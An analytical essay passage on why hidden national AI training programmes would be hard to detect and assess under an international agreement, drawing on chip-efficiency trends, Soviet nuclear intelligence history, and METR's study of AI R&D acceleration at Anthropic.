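Every year developers need less electricity to train a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the amount of calculation chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, work that now takes one gigawatt would take 100 megawatts in about five years and 10 megawatts in about ten. Better algorithms also reduce the calculation needed. If, for example, they halved it every year, the same work would take 10 megawatts in about four years, and a detectable programme could become undetectable in that time.

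The usual reply is that a hidden programme with fixed computing power would fall further behind the leading developers, and a government that wanted to catch up would have to build something large enough to see. Epoch found that the computing power used to train the most advanced models was growing about fivefold a year.

This reply holds during a race but not under an agreement that stops it. If every country froze its largest training runs, a hidden programme could eventually catch up just by using better chips and algorithms. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and their ability to find small sites might not improve fast enough. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think that tracking new chips will remain possible as the limits fall, but that finding hidden computers will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

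A strict count of every new chip would help, because a hidden site could not easily replace its old ones. But the count would miss chips that a government had hidden before the agreement began, and better algorithms could still make those chips more useful.

### No fallout

Training an AI model releases nothing that an aircraft could collect on a filter, so a government could finish training a powerful model without any event as easy to detect as a bomb test. The trained model is a set of computer files, which the government could copy and move elsewhere before anyone found the data centre.

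However, Western analysts located the main Soviet plants through returnees, letters, photographs and purchases rather than fallout, and most of those methods have a modern equivalent. A programme that used a model widely would also need many chips to run it, which would give analysts another chance to find them.

The lack of fallout matters more for deciding when a programme has succeeded. Enriched uranium is probably the closest Soviet comparison, because analysts remained unsure of its output for years after they had a good figure for the electricity used to make it. AI would be harder to assess, because a warhead needs a fairly predictable amount of uranium, while two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do.

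### Finding computers and judging models

Even a complete list of a country's computers would not show how capable its AI models were. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Although Anthropic had agreed to the study and was not hiding its existence, its data centres or most of its products, METR still needed much private information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

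METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that on one of METR's measures, scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. So even with access to the company's records, METR got a result that depended partly on which models it compared.

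Readers outside the company can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant. A spy who stole the same documents would have had the same difficulty interpreting them, and probably no one to explain them.

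METR and Anthropic also disagreed about the company's July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data, so lack of access alone can't explain the disagreement.

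This is a serious problem for proposals that rely on spying to keep rival AI programmes in check. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to it. To carry out such a threat at the right time, a government would need to know how far the rival's models had advanced as well as where its data centres were. If it acted on the number of chips alone, it might attack a harmless project, or wait too long to attack a smaller one that had found a better method.
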